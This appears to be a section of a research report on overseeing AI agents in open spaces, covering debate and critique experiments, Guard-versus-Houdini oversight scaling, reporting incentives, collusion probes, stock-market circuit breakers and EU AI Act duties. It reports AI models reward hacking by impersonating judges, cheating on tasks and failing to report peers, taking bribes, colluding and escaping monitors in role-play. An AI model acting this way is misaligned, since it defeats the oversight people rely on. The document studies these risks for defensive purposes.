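Early results were encouraging when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked the quotations. AI judges answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly without help, 54 per cent with a consultant and 76 per cent after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60, 78 and 88 per cent. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

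*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate did better on all of them, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text. When the judge and the debaters had the same information, the gain was small or absent. The debaters may therefore have helped mainly by finding the right passages.

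More recent experiments clarify when debate helps a judge who can see everything. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference, and judges did much less checking of their own once it had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but this explanation fits the transcripts.

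Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge providing the rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. When a critic trained alongside the model, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers. But in early trials the critic won nearly every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it.

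Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges gained more from debate than AI judges did. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a consultant did not improve it. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could have been chance. Combining the weighted votes of several people worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

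People can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used tricks such as needless jargon or logical fallacies. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might have a smaller effect. But a model trained to win would also keep the tricks that worked.

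The advantage of arguing for the truth may be shrinking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had a smaller persuasive advantage when language models argued for them than when people did, and suggests the advantage might shrink further as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2024, but their judges could rely on verified quotations.

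### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a stronger system. They set up four games between an overseer, the Guard, and an AI trying to defeat it, the Houdini. They rated each model's skill in each role with Elo scores, as in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

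When the Guard and the Houdini have equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers then estimated how these scores change with a model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. A model's lead in a game can be larger or smaller than its lead in general ability.

They also allowed the overseer to proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every stage must succeed, so four stages with a 90 per cent chance each would succeed together only 66 per cent of the time. With the best number of stages for each game, the estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability were:

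| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden adversary through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap widens. Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing, although it seems far better than the rates for the other games. Mafia is the most like an open group because the adversary hides among the other players, but the villagers know that there is exactly one adversary and that nobody new can join. The models were only pretending to be hostile, and they are now old, so the estimates are better evidence of the general trend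 than of how any present system would perform.

### What these methods assume

Each of these methods depends on some of the following conditions:

- The overseer knows who is taking part.
- The overseer sets the question.
- The models that check each other have opposed incentives.
- The record is complete.
- There is time to judge before anything takes effect.

An experimenter can arrange all of these, but the host of an open forum can't count on any of them.

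Debaters in experiments are usually copies of one model and therefore equally strong. On a forum, an agent defending a post might be much more capable than its critic, or one operator might run both and make the critic lose on purpose. A losing agent could also leave and return under another name with a different story, and the handwriting experiment showed how much a liar gains from that freedom. Debate between a forum's own agents therefore fails without reliable identities. Even a correct verdict may have no consequences, because overseers may identify the agent at fault but be unable to trace it to anyone accountable, as Reid and colleagues point out.

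Recursive reward modelling, weak-to-strong training and debate training fail in an open group because they all involve changing a model, and a host can't retrain visiting agents. The benefits that Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 also seem to depend on the model and its critic learning together, which agents from rival developers don't normally do. In preliminary trials with a ready-made critic that didn't learn, results were no better than with no critic, or worse.

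A debate can't start without a claim to dispute, and nobody sets one on a forum. The host of the chair market would have had to suspect the three sellers before it could ask whether they had colluded. A critique model is better suited to forums because it can look for faults in any thread. But if it sometimes invents faults and real misconduct is rare, most of its objections will be false.

Opposed incentives are just as hard to guarantee. Irving and colleagues warned that if both debaters could win, they might collude on consistent lies. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, a possibility their experiment didn't cover. Agents on a forum can often gain more by sharing answers than by exposing each other. Cooperation can help a judge if the agents are honest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026)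 tested a format in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. It beat debate by an average of 6.3 per cent with the weakest judges, though it did slightly worse with stronger ones. But if the models have agreed to lie, a judge who relies on their agreement has no protection.

Debate and critique also fail wherever the record has gaps, because a critic can't object to a message it has never seen. Irving and colleagues compare this to arguing over whether a coin landed heads when nobody will ever reveal the coin. In Khan's experiment, a program could check every quotation against the full story. But Moltbook's host had only the posts, not the instructions that produced them, and for a few days outsiders could alter the posts.

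Finally, training can take weeks because nobody is relying on the model yet, but agents on DseWiki could use a post as soon as it appeared, so a debate over each post would end too late to stop them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol for overseeing systems after deployment, while they act in a series of steps. However, an overseer using it would presumably need to be able to hold back the next step, and a forum's host can't control what an agent does elsewhere.

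### When it pays to keep silent

A host could try to create opposed incentives by rewarding agents that report one another. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly and one of them is breaking the rules. The other gains 1 in every round that it keeps silent, perhaps because the rule-breaker shares answers with it. If it reports, it gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight that it gives to the next round relative to the current one, between 0 and 1. Keeping silent for ever is then worth:

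1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

An agent does at least as well by staying silent as by reporting if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 5, which means δ is at least 0.8. Silence is worth 2 to an agent with a δ of 0.5, which therefore does better by reporting, and 10 to an agent with a δ of 0.9.

Shorter pairings make silence less valuable. If the host separates the agents after n rounds, silence is worth (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). For an agent with a δ of 0.9, that is about 4.7 after six rounds and 5.2 after seven, so the agent does better by reporting if the pairing lasts six rounds or fewer. If pairings instead break up at random, with a 20 per cent chance after each round, the effective weight on the next round falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and silence is worth about 3.6. Agents in an open space may already come and go this quickly, but they could agree to meet again on another site.

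The host could instead increase the reward. With a reward of 20, staying silent is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.95. But larger rewards attract false reports. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that whistleblowing by artificial agents needs verification and protection against false reports and gaming. If a false report has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the host, a reward of 20 makes it worth 2 on average. The host could require a deposit that an agent loses if the host rejects its report. Any deposit above about 2.2 would make false reports unprofitable. A deposit wouldn't stop an operator from running one agent that breaks the rules and another that reports the first, because those reports would be true.

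Agents also may not respond to such incentives as the calculation assumes. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one test contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted fourth agent announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. The other agents mentioned this in their final reports 31 per cent of the time when told that an auditor read the chat, and 29 per cent when not told. The rate differed far more between models, with Claude models reporting the cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of cases and the others in 0 to 20 per cent.

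The experiment offered no reward for reporting, so it can't show what a payment would do. But it suggests that a host's chance of receiving reports depends much more on which models its visitors run on than on whether it tells them about an auditor. Telling agents about the auditor also doubled how often they broke a rule against discussing their tasks. What the scripted agent said affected how often other agents cheated. They cheated 62.9 per cent of the time when it said nothing, 66.2 per cent when it admitted cheating and 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the faulty test honestly.

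### Putting agents in charge of other agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes another option, which is to appoint overseer agents that have no stake in what the other agents are competing for. An experiment by Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, shows why this matters. In each of 4,320 games, five agents received 10 points each per round and could put some into a shared pool. Contributions increased the group's total earnings, but each agent could earn more by letting the others contribute. One agent, the leader, could fine those who held back, and the others could offer the leader private payments.

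Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on agents that offered bribes, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes, but their leaders set fines so badly that the group lost some of the gains from cooperation. Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines had mixed effects. When one agent always held back and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publication reduced the group's earnings. Seeing misconduct may do little good if the agents who see it can't remove the leader.

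Baltaji and Varshney also cite a study in which overseer agents failed to flag collusion that took place in public channels. In another study they cite, open channels helped cheating spread but also let honest agents detect and organise against it. So opening a channel to other agents doesn't reliably produce oversight.

Researchers have also begun to test tools for detecting collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) measures how far a coalition's actions depart from what would serve the whole team, and uses a model to examine the coalition's messages. The departure measure requires a shared goal, which visitors to a forum usually don't have. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a group of agents holds four rounds of public discussion and then votes, while some may be secretly colluding. The test includes honest groups that look suspicious, such as agents that coordinate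 honestly in a private channel or that refuse instructions to collude. A host could use similar cases to estimate a monitor's false positive rate. But the monitor in this study also reads the agents' internal activations, which a host can't see.

### Debates over flagged incidents

The strongest argument for using these methods in open spaces is that a host can apply them after a monitor has flagged something. By then the host has a definite question and a record that no longer changes. The suspected agents don't have to take part, because the host can have one copy of its own model argue that there was misconduct and another argue that there wasn't, and reward only the winner. If the host has frozen the accounts, it also has some time. This restores every condition the methods need except a complete record.

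In the chair market, one model would argue that the three sellers had colluded, and the other that they had independently responded to the same public prices. The debaters would read every price change so that the host and a human judge wouldn't have to, and they could quote entries for a program to check against the log. The dispute might narrow to whether one seller ever changed its price before a competitor's new price was public. If it did so repeatedly, that would suggest the sellers were communicating outside the market.

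This resembles the cases where debate has worked best, in which the judge hasn't read a long text and the debaters can quote from it. But it also resembles the detective stories in which rhetorical tricks swayed human judges. Short word limits and a panel of people with weighted votes might reduce that risk, though neither has been tested on an incident like this. Where possible, the debaters should run on a different model from the suspects, to avoid the doubts that Wijk and colleagues had about their own AI assistants.

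For most flags, a single critic that reads the whole thread would take less compute than a debate and might do nearly as well, judging by the results of Elasky and colleagues. It could notice a forbidden payment split into five small ones. Its objections should point to particular messages so the judge can check them. The host could keep debate for contested cases with serious consequences. On the chair market, the verdict would come too late for the people who had already overpaid, but it could help the host decide whether to restore the listings or close the accounts.

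## Stock-market safeguards and proposals for supervised agent markets

Trading programs can do serious damage in less than a minute, so stock exchanges and regulators have built safeguards that stop trading before anyone has worked out what went wrong. Many of these safeguards date from the years after the "flash crash" of 2010.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered much of the loss. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official report, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published that September. The regulators identified the main trigger as a fund manager that started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect its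 shares against a fall. E-Mini futures are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same manager had needed five hours some months earlier for a sale at least as large, with people handling part of it.

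High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts first. They avoid holding large amounts, so they soon sold again, often to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund manager's program sold faster when trading volume rose. Under its 9 per cent rule, those 27,000 contracts alone would have led it to sell about 2,400 more, although the traders had kept only about 200.

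The price fell 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds, after falling about 3 per cent in the previous few minutes. Buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $58 million. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause led to the recovery. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators also judged the pause effective.

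The pause covered only futures, and the problems in ordinary shares were just beginning. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved strangely, and when many of them stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent above or below the shares' 2:40 prices, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed but let many others at bad prices stand.

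Stopping was sensible for each firm but harmful when many did it together. AI agents could cause the same problem if thousands of them run on one model and all stop at the same sign of trouble while other systems depend on them.

Knight Capital, a large broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own trading program, not the actions of other firms' programs. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left an unused function in the program that sent its orders to exchanges. A faulty update reactivated that function, and the program could no longer recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders.

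An internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it could have exposed the fault almost immediately. Knight failed to comply with an SEC rule, in effect since the year before, that required brokers to have adequate controls. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

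### The safeguards now in force

Stock markets currently combine automatic trading pauses, which exchanges apply to everyone, with checks that each broker applies to its own orders. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the thresholds for the pauses. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, explains what brokers must check.

| Safeguard | Trigger | What happens |
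|---|---|---|
| Price limit on one stock | The price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 pm | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | Trading ends for the day |
| Broker's check before trading | An order looks mistaken or duplicated, or would exceed a credit or capital limit | The broker blocks the order |
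| Kill switch | A firm's own program behaves abnormally | The firm halts the program |

Suppose a stock has a 5 per cent band and its price has averaged $50 over the past five minutes. Nobody may trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price reaches either limit and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, the pause begins. Bands are wider for smaller companies and low-priced stocks.

FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, from the body that oversees US brokers, explains that all other markets must observe a pause. A trader therefore can't avoid the pause by sending an order elsewhere. The listing exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. Market-wide halts are much rarer, but TD Ameritrade's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers* counts four days with halts in March 2020.

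Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash. In 2012, the SEC required the exchanges to build a shared record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks each order from entry to execution or cancellation and links it to a customer through a code. An investigator can use it to follow one customer across several brokers and exchanges, which no party in the chair market could have done.

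### When the pauses caused trouble

On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, US share prices dropped sharply when trading opened at 9:30. Price limits triggered 1,278 trading pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares), an average of more than three pauses each. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted 302 paused funds out of 1,569.

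A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds. When those shares aren't trading, traders can't easily tell what the fund is worth, so they are less willing to buy it as it falls. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the start of trading for nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Late openings can't explain everything, though, because the price of a large fund that held only Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, and all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. SEC staff described the day in detail but reached no clear conclusion about the cause.

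The price limits had a design fault that was easier to identify. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60 per cent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. About 770 pauses therefore interrupted a recovery. The rules were meant for trouble in a single stock, such as a mistyped order. According to an analysis published by Hedge Fund Alpha, using them on hundreds of securities at once delayed the return to normal prices. The ICI, a fund industry body, reported that some pauses began within a minute of a security's opening or reopening. Where a pause followed a reopening, the previous one had evidently not given traders enough time or information to settle on a price.

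The market-wide halt, which was meant for general falls like this one, was never triggered. It depends on the S&P 500 index, which understated the fall because it used Friday's closing price for any New York share that hadn't opened yet. According to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index fell 5.2 per cent at most, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 per cent. A fall of that size in the index would have triggered a halt.

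A 15-minute halt might not have helped much, because it would have lasted well past the worst of the fall. The fund reached its lowest price by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. But a halt would have given the New York exchange time to open trading in most of its remaining shares, so that traders could price the funds again.

The SEC later approved changes to how stocks reopen (Federal Register, 2017), and a pause now lasts until the stock's main exchange has reopened it. Regulators found this problem only after a real failure, five years after the first single-stock pauses, and they had complete price data to study. The host of an agent market would have much less information when setting its first thresholds.

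### A design for supervised agent markets

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose using tools like these in markets where AI agents deal with one another. They worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, and think it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth combine the results into a report that none could have written alone. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the group can do.

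Tomašev and colleagues propose a design with four layers: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They accept that the layers work well together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful acts, and their failures are unrelated, all three together miss only 0.1 per cent. But if 5 per cent of harmful acts can get past every safeguard for the same reason, adding more safeguards of the same kind never brings the figure below 5 per cent. Monitors that run on the same model as the agents they watch might well share such a weakness.

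**Controlled entry.** Agents would have to meet minimum standards before joining, such as certified resistance to attacks and a reliable way for overseers to stop them. Each would run in its own sandbox inside a larger one. They would get outside information through approved gateways instead of browsing the web, and a person would check actions such as payments before they affected the real world. The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but each action that does so is also a possible escape route. Tomašev and colleagues don't say how to balance usefulness against safety, and they suggest testing designs on narrow uses first. They concede that agents could produce more requests than people can check.

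**Identity.** Every agent would have a cryptographic key registered in a central directory and linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agents it created would be linked to the same owner. The agent would sign its messages with a private key, and others would use the matching public key to check the signature. The proposal doesn't settle who would run the directory or how they would find an agent whose creator never registered it. A valid signature also proves only that the sender had the key, so anyone who copied an agent's key, as outsiders could on Moltbook, could sign in its name.

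**Reputation and deposits.** Agents would build a reputation through their behaviour and quickly lose access after a serious breach. The system would have to prevent owners from escaping a bad reputation by registering again or improving a good one with fake partners, but the researchers don't specify how. Before taking on important work, an agent would place a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

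The size of that deposit depends on how accurate the overseer is. Suppose an agent can gain £1,000 by cheating, keeps the money either way, and has a 20 per cent chance of losing its deposit. Cheating stops being profitable once:

0.20 × deposit > £1,000

The deposit must therefore exceed £5,000. If the overseer also wrongly judges 1 per cent of honest work to be cheating, an honest agent loses £50 per task on average. If the overseer caught half of the cheats, the deposit could fall to £2,000 and the honest agent's average loss to £20. Better detection reduces honest agents' losses as well as making the market harder to cheat. Tomašev and colleagues give no error rates or amounts.

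A circuit breaker for an agent market would be a program that watches for warning signs, such as a jump in the number of transactions or one group taking most of the computing power. It could respond first by raising fees or limiting the speed of particular agents, and in the worst case by pausing all non-essential activity. People would investigate before the market fully reopened. The thresholds and the definition of essential activity are still undecided.

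The researchers want some triggers to be secret and to change over time, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds. Secrecy can make people less willing to trade because they don't know what the exchange will do. After the flash crash, regulators heard complaints from traders who hadn't known which trades the exchanges would cancel. A market could publish what each kind of pause does while keeping the exact trigger secret.

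A circuit breaker also reacts to sudden change, and much harm is gradual. In the chair market, the price rose from £50 to £80 overnight. If it rose steadily over 12 hours, it increased by only about 0.33 per cent every five minutes, so a 5 per cent band that followed the recent average would never have triggered a pause. A fixed ceiling would have caught the increase, but it would also block a fair rise when chairs are scarce.

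**Independent overseers.** Tomašev and colleagues propose several separate bodies with the power to watch the market, investigate incidents and intervene. Their staff would need training, good tools and protection from manipulation by the agents. Stopping an agent would also mean stopping any work it had passed to others, so the market would have to track delegated tasks and have a safe way to restart them. Tomašev and colleagues don't say who would appoint or pay the overseers, or what would happen if two of them disagreed. They do warn that whoever captured the central systems these bodies would depend on could turn those systems off or use them against others.

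**Watching the network.** Monitoring programs would map which agents deal with which, and look for a stable, closely connected group that suddenly becomes able to solve new kinds of problem. It would be more worrying if the group were also gathering resources. One simple measure of closeness is density:

density = actual links / possible links

If a group of 20 agents uses 150 of its 190 possible links, its density is 79 per cent, which would stand out in a market where the average is 1 per cent. An ordinary project team would stand out too. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would have looked like such a group, since they worked closely together and produced something none of them was likely to produce alone. The researchers don't provide a test to distinguish a suspicious group from an ordinary team. They add that agents may be hard to follow from one day to the next because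 operators can copy or delete them.

### Prices for bad behaviour

Tomašev and colleagues would also make agents pay for costs they impose on others. An agent that fills a shared database with material that is 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee for each addition, while one that contributes something new would pay little. A very small charge on every interaction could discourage floods of requests. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, one run produced 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. At a tenth of a penny per request, those would have cost £2,400, or more than £20 per accepted job. An agent that needed only one request for each job would have paid a tenth of a penny per job. The charge would work only if someone had told the agents to limit their costs. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such charges have drawbacks, and an obvious one is that a rich operator can afford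 to pay them.

Charges and lost deposits are harder to justify when nobody broke a rule. Baronchelli describes a study by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models, and small changes to innocent-looking instructions altered how much prices rose. An overseer looking for a secret agreement would find none. Changing the market's rules, for example by showing competitors' prices only after a delay, might help buyers more than punishing any seller.

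In such a market, careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take computing power and time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more, but customers would have to value the certificate and trust its issuer. They admit that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice. The design is therefore best read as a list of the parts a supervised market needs, without specific values for the difficult settings.

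### Identifiers and shared infrastructure

Most of these tools depend on knowing which agent did what. Chan and colleagues, who had proposed agent identifiers in 2024, widened the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They compare the systems agents need with the shared protocols that make the internet usable. Some of this infrastructure would link an agent to a person or company and certify facts about the agent. Some would give agents their own channel to a website, separate from the one human visitors use. Other parts would collect incident reports and undo an agent's actions.

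A separate channel for agents would have let the Wikimedia Foundation slow their queries in May 2026 without affecting human readers. But agents that have something to gain by looking like people would avoid the channel, so a site would still need ways to recognise them.

Agent protocols include some of these ideas. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent helps them find and message one another. Under Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a card listing its skills and its provider, much like the one Chan and colleagues had suggested. The card helps other agents decide whom to ask for help, but it doesn't by itself establish that the named provider is legally responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues would require for entry. The US project on agent identity had also postponed work on outside agents, the group for which hosts most needed standards.

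Tomašev and colleagues point out that the same protocols could help a patchwork AGI form, because they make it easier for agents to find and combine skills. Communication standards have spread because they are useful to every developer, but accountability standards mostly benefit other people, so a market or a law may have to make them a condition of entry.

### What happens when agents trade

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace (2025), to study how agents behave as buyers and sellers. Their experiments included 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The best models achieved nearly optimal outcomes for customers, but only when search results were ideal, and they did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models favoured the first offer, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality.

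If a safety check delays an agent's offer by two seconds and the customer's agent takes the first offer it sees, the business may lose the sale. The market's host could remove this disadvantage for careful agents by collecting offers for, say, ten seconds and then showing them all at once in random order. This would be a small change to the market, and nobody would have to retrain the agents.

Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a similar experiment by Anthropic with real goods, in which Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees during a week in December 2025. The agents negotiated on Slack without human help. In some runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees whose agents ran on Opus got higher prices when selling and paid lower prices when buying. In two simulated runs, a broken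 folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they got worse deals. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did, because they couldn't see what deal a better agent would have got. A host that relied on complaints would have missed the problem. The host could detect it by comparing prices for similar goods across many sales, which only the host can do, but it would need to know which model each agent ran on.

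Neither experiment tested the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Both had invited participants and a single organisation in charge, so neither can show whether deposits or circuit breakers would work against operators who wanted to defeat them. The simulated market would be a good place to test them, since researchers could add dishonest sellers and change one rule at a time.

### Can agents leave?

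Bariach and his co-author Harry Law argue that safety depends on the environment as much as on the agents. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with all the fish. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats will turn back next time. Similarly, well-behaved agents may lose out to agents that ignore the rules, and training the first group won't change the second. Bariach and Law still consider training essential, but they want equally serious work on the conditions under which agents interact.

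One objection to supervised markets is that agents can go elsewhere. When one wiki became difficult to use, OpenAI's agents had other wikis available. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* describes a more extreme case, in which groups of agents run on models from several companies and on dozens of cloud services, so that no single provider could shut them down. Its author has met people who say they intend to release such groups deliberately. Strict rules might therefore drive away the agents that most need supervision.

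A trader can't avoid a trading pause by moving to another US stock exchange, because every market must observe it. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want international rules so that no country becomes a haven for dangerous agents, but these would be difficult to arrange. Baronchelli thinks a few platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

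Whether agents leave also depends on what they need. An agent that sells chairs must find buyers, receive money and arrange delivery. If payment companies and large marketplaces accept only registered agents, leaving means giving up most of the business. An agent that wants to pass on an answer needs only a page that another agent can read, and the internet has an enormous number of those. Bariach and Law's argument is therefore convincing for trade but much weaker for communication. A supervised market can keep agents honest about what they sell there, but it can't stop them from agreeing on prices elsewhere, though its supervisors could still see the resulting prices.

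### What an exchange has that a forum lacks

Only approved firms can send orders directly to a stock exchange, and everyone else must go through one of them. A broker has capital, a licence and a business to lose, so regulators can punish it even if the customer disappears. Knight paid a penalty, had to hire an outside consultant to review its controls, and lost far more in the market. On a forum such as Moltbook, where an owner could register with an email address and a post on X, an owner loses very little by being banned. A forum could accept agents only through companies that vouch for them and pay for the damage they cause, but it would lose many of its members and much of its openness.

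An exchange also has a price, a single number that a program can use to decide when to act. Online shops can use prices this way too. Baronchelli recounts how, in 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology book cost more than $23 million. Requiring a person to approve any tenfold increase would have stopped them early. Forums have no equivalent number for harm. The rate of posting would have worked on DseWiki, where normal traffic was almost zero. On Moltbook, however, the number of comments rose and fell by millions within days, and a single post with stolen passwords would not have affected it. Even a safeguard based on price can go wrong if the program calculates the price from old data, as happened on 24 August 2015.

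Finally, exchanges can cancel trades, which makes a fast, crude safeguard acceptable because people can later correct some of its mistakes. Even on exchanges, this has limits. In 2010 they cancelled only trades more than 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so investors who had sold at half the usual price kept their losses. A market for agents could do better by holding each payment for an hour before releasing it. A forum can delete a message, but not from the memory of an agent that has already read it. The closest equivalent to a reversible trade would be to delay each message long enough for a monitor to read it before other agents can. A five-minute delay would hardly matter to agents discussing philosophy, but it would have made DseWiki almost useless to an agent with 65 seconds to answer.

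## Who may read the logs and order a stop

Regulators can require a broker to keep records and order it to stop trading because the broker needs a licence. An agent needs no licence to post on a forum or query a stranger's server, so any duty to log its actions or stop it has to come from more general law. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It requires logs, human oversight and incident reports for some AI systems, but the EU has postponed most of these duties until at least December 2027. Most of the relevant duties already in force apply to developers of the most capable models.

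### What the EU AI Act requires

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act. However, most of the Act's duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it performs a safety function in a regulated product such as a lift, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, including education, justice and recruitment. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, but one that sells chairs isn't, even if it deals with many other agents.

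In the Act, a "deployer" is roughly an operator, but the term excludes people using AI for private purposes. The "provider" of a system is whoever puts it on the market, which may be the model's developer or another company that built an agent around the model. The Act has no separate role for a host whose site the agents visit.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed |
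| Keep logs under their control for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed |
| Make it possible for people to oversee and interrupt the system, and assign people to do so | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed |
| Report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days | Providers of high-risk systems | In effect postponed, because it depends on the high-risk rules |
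| Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of systems that interact with people | In force since August 2026 |

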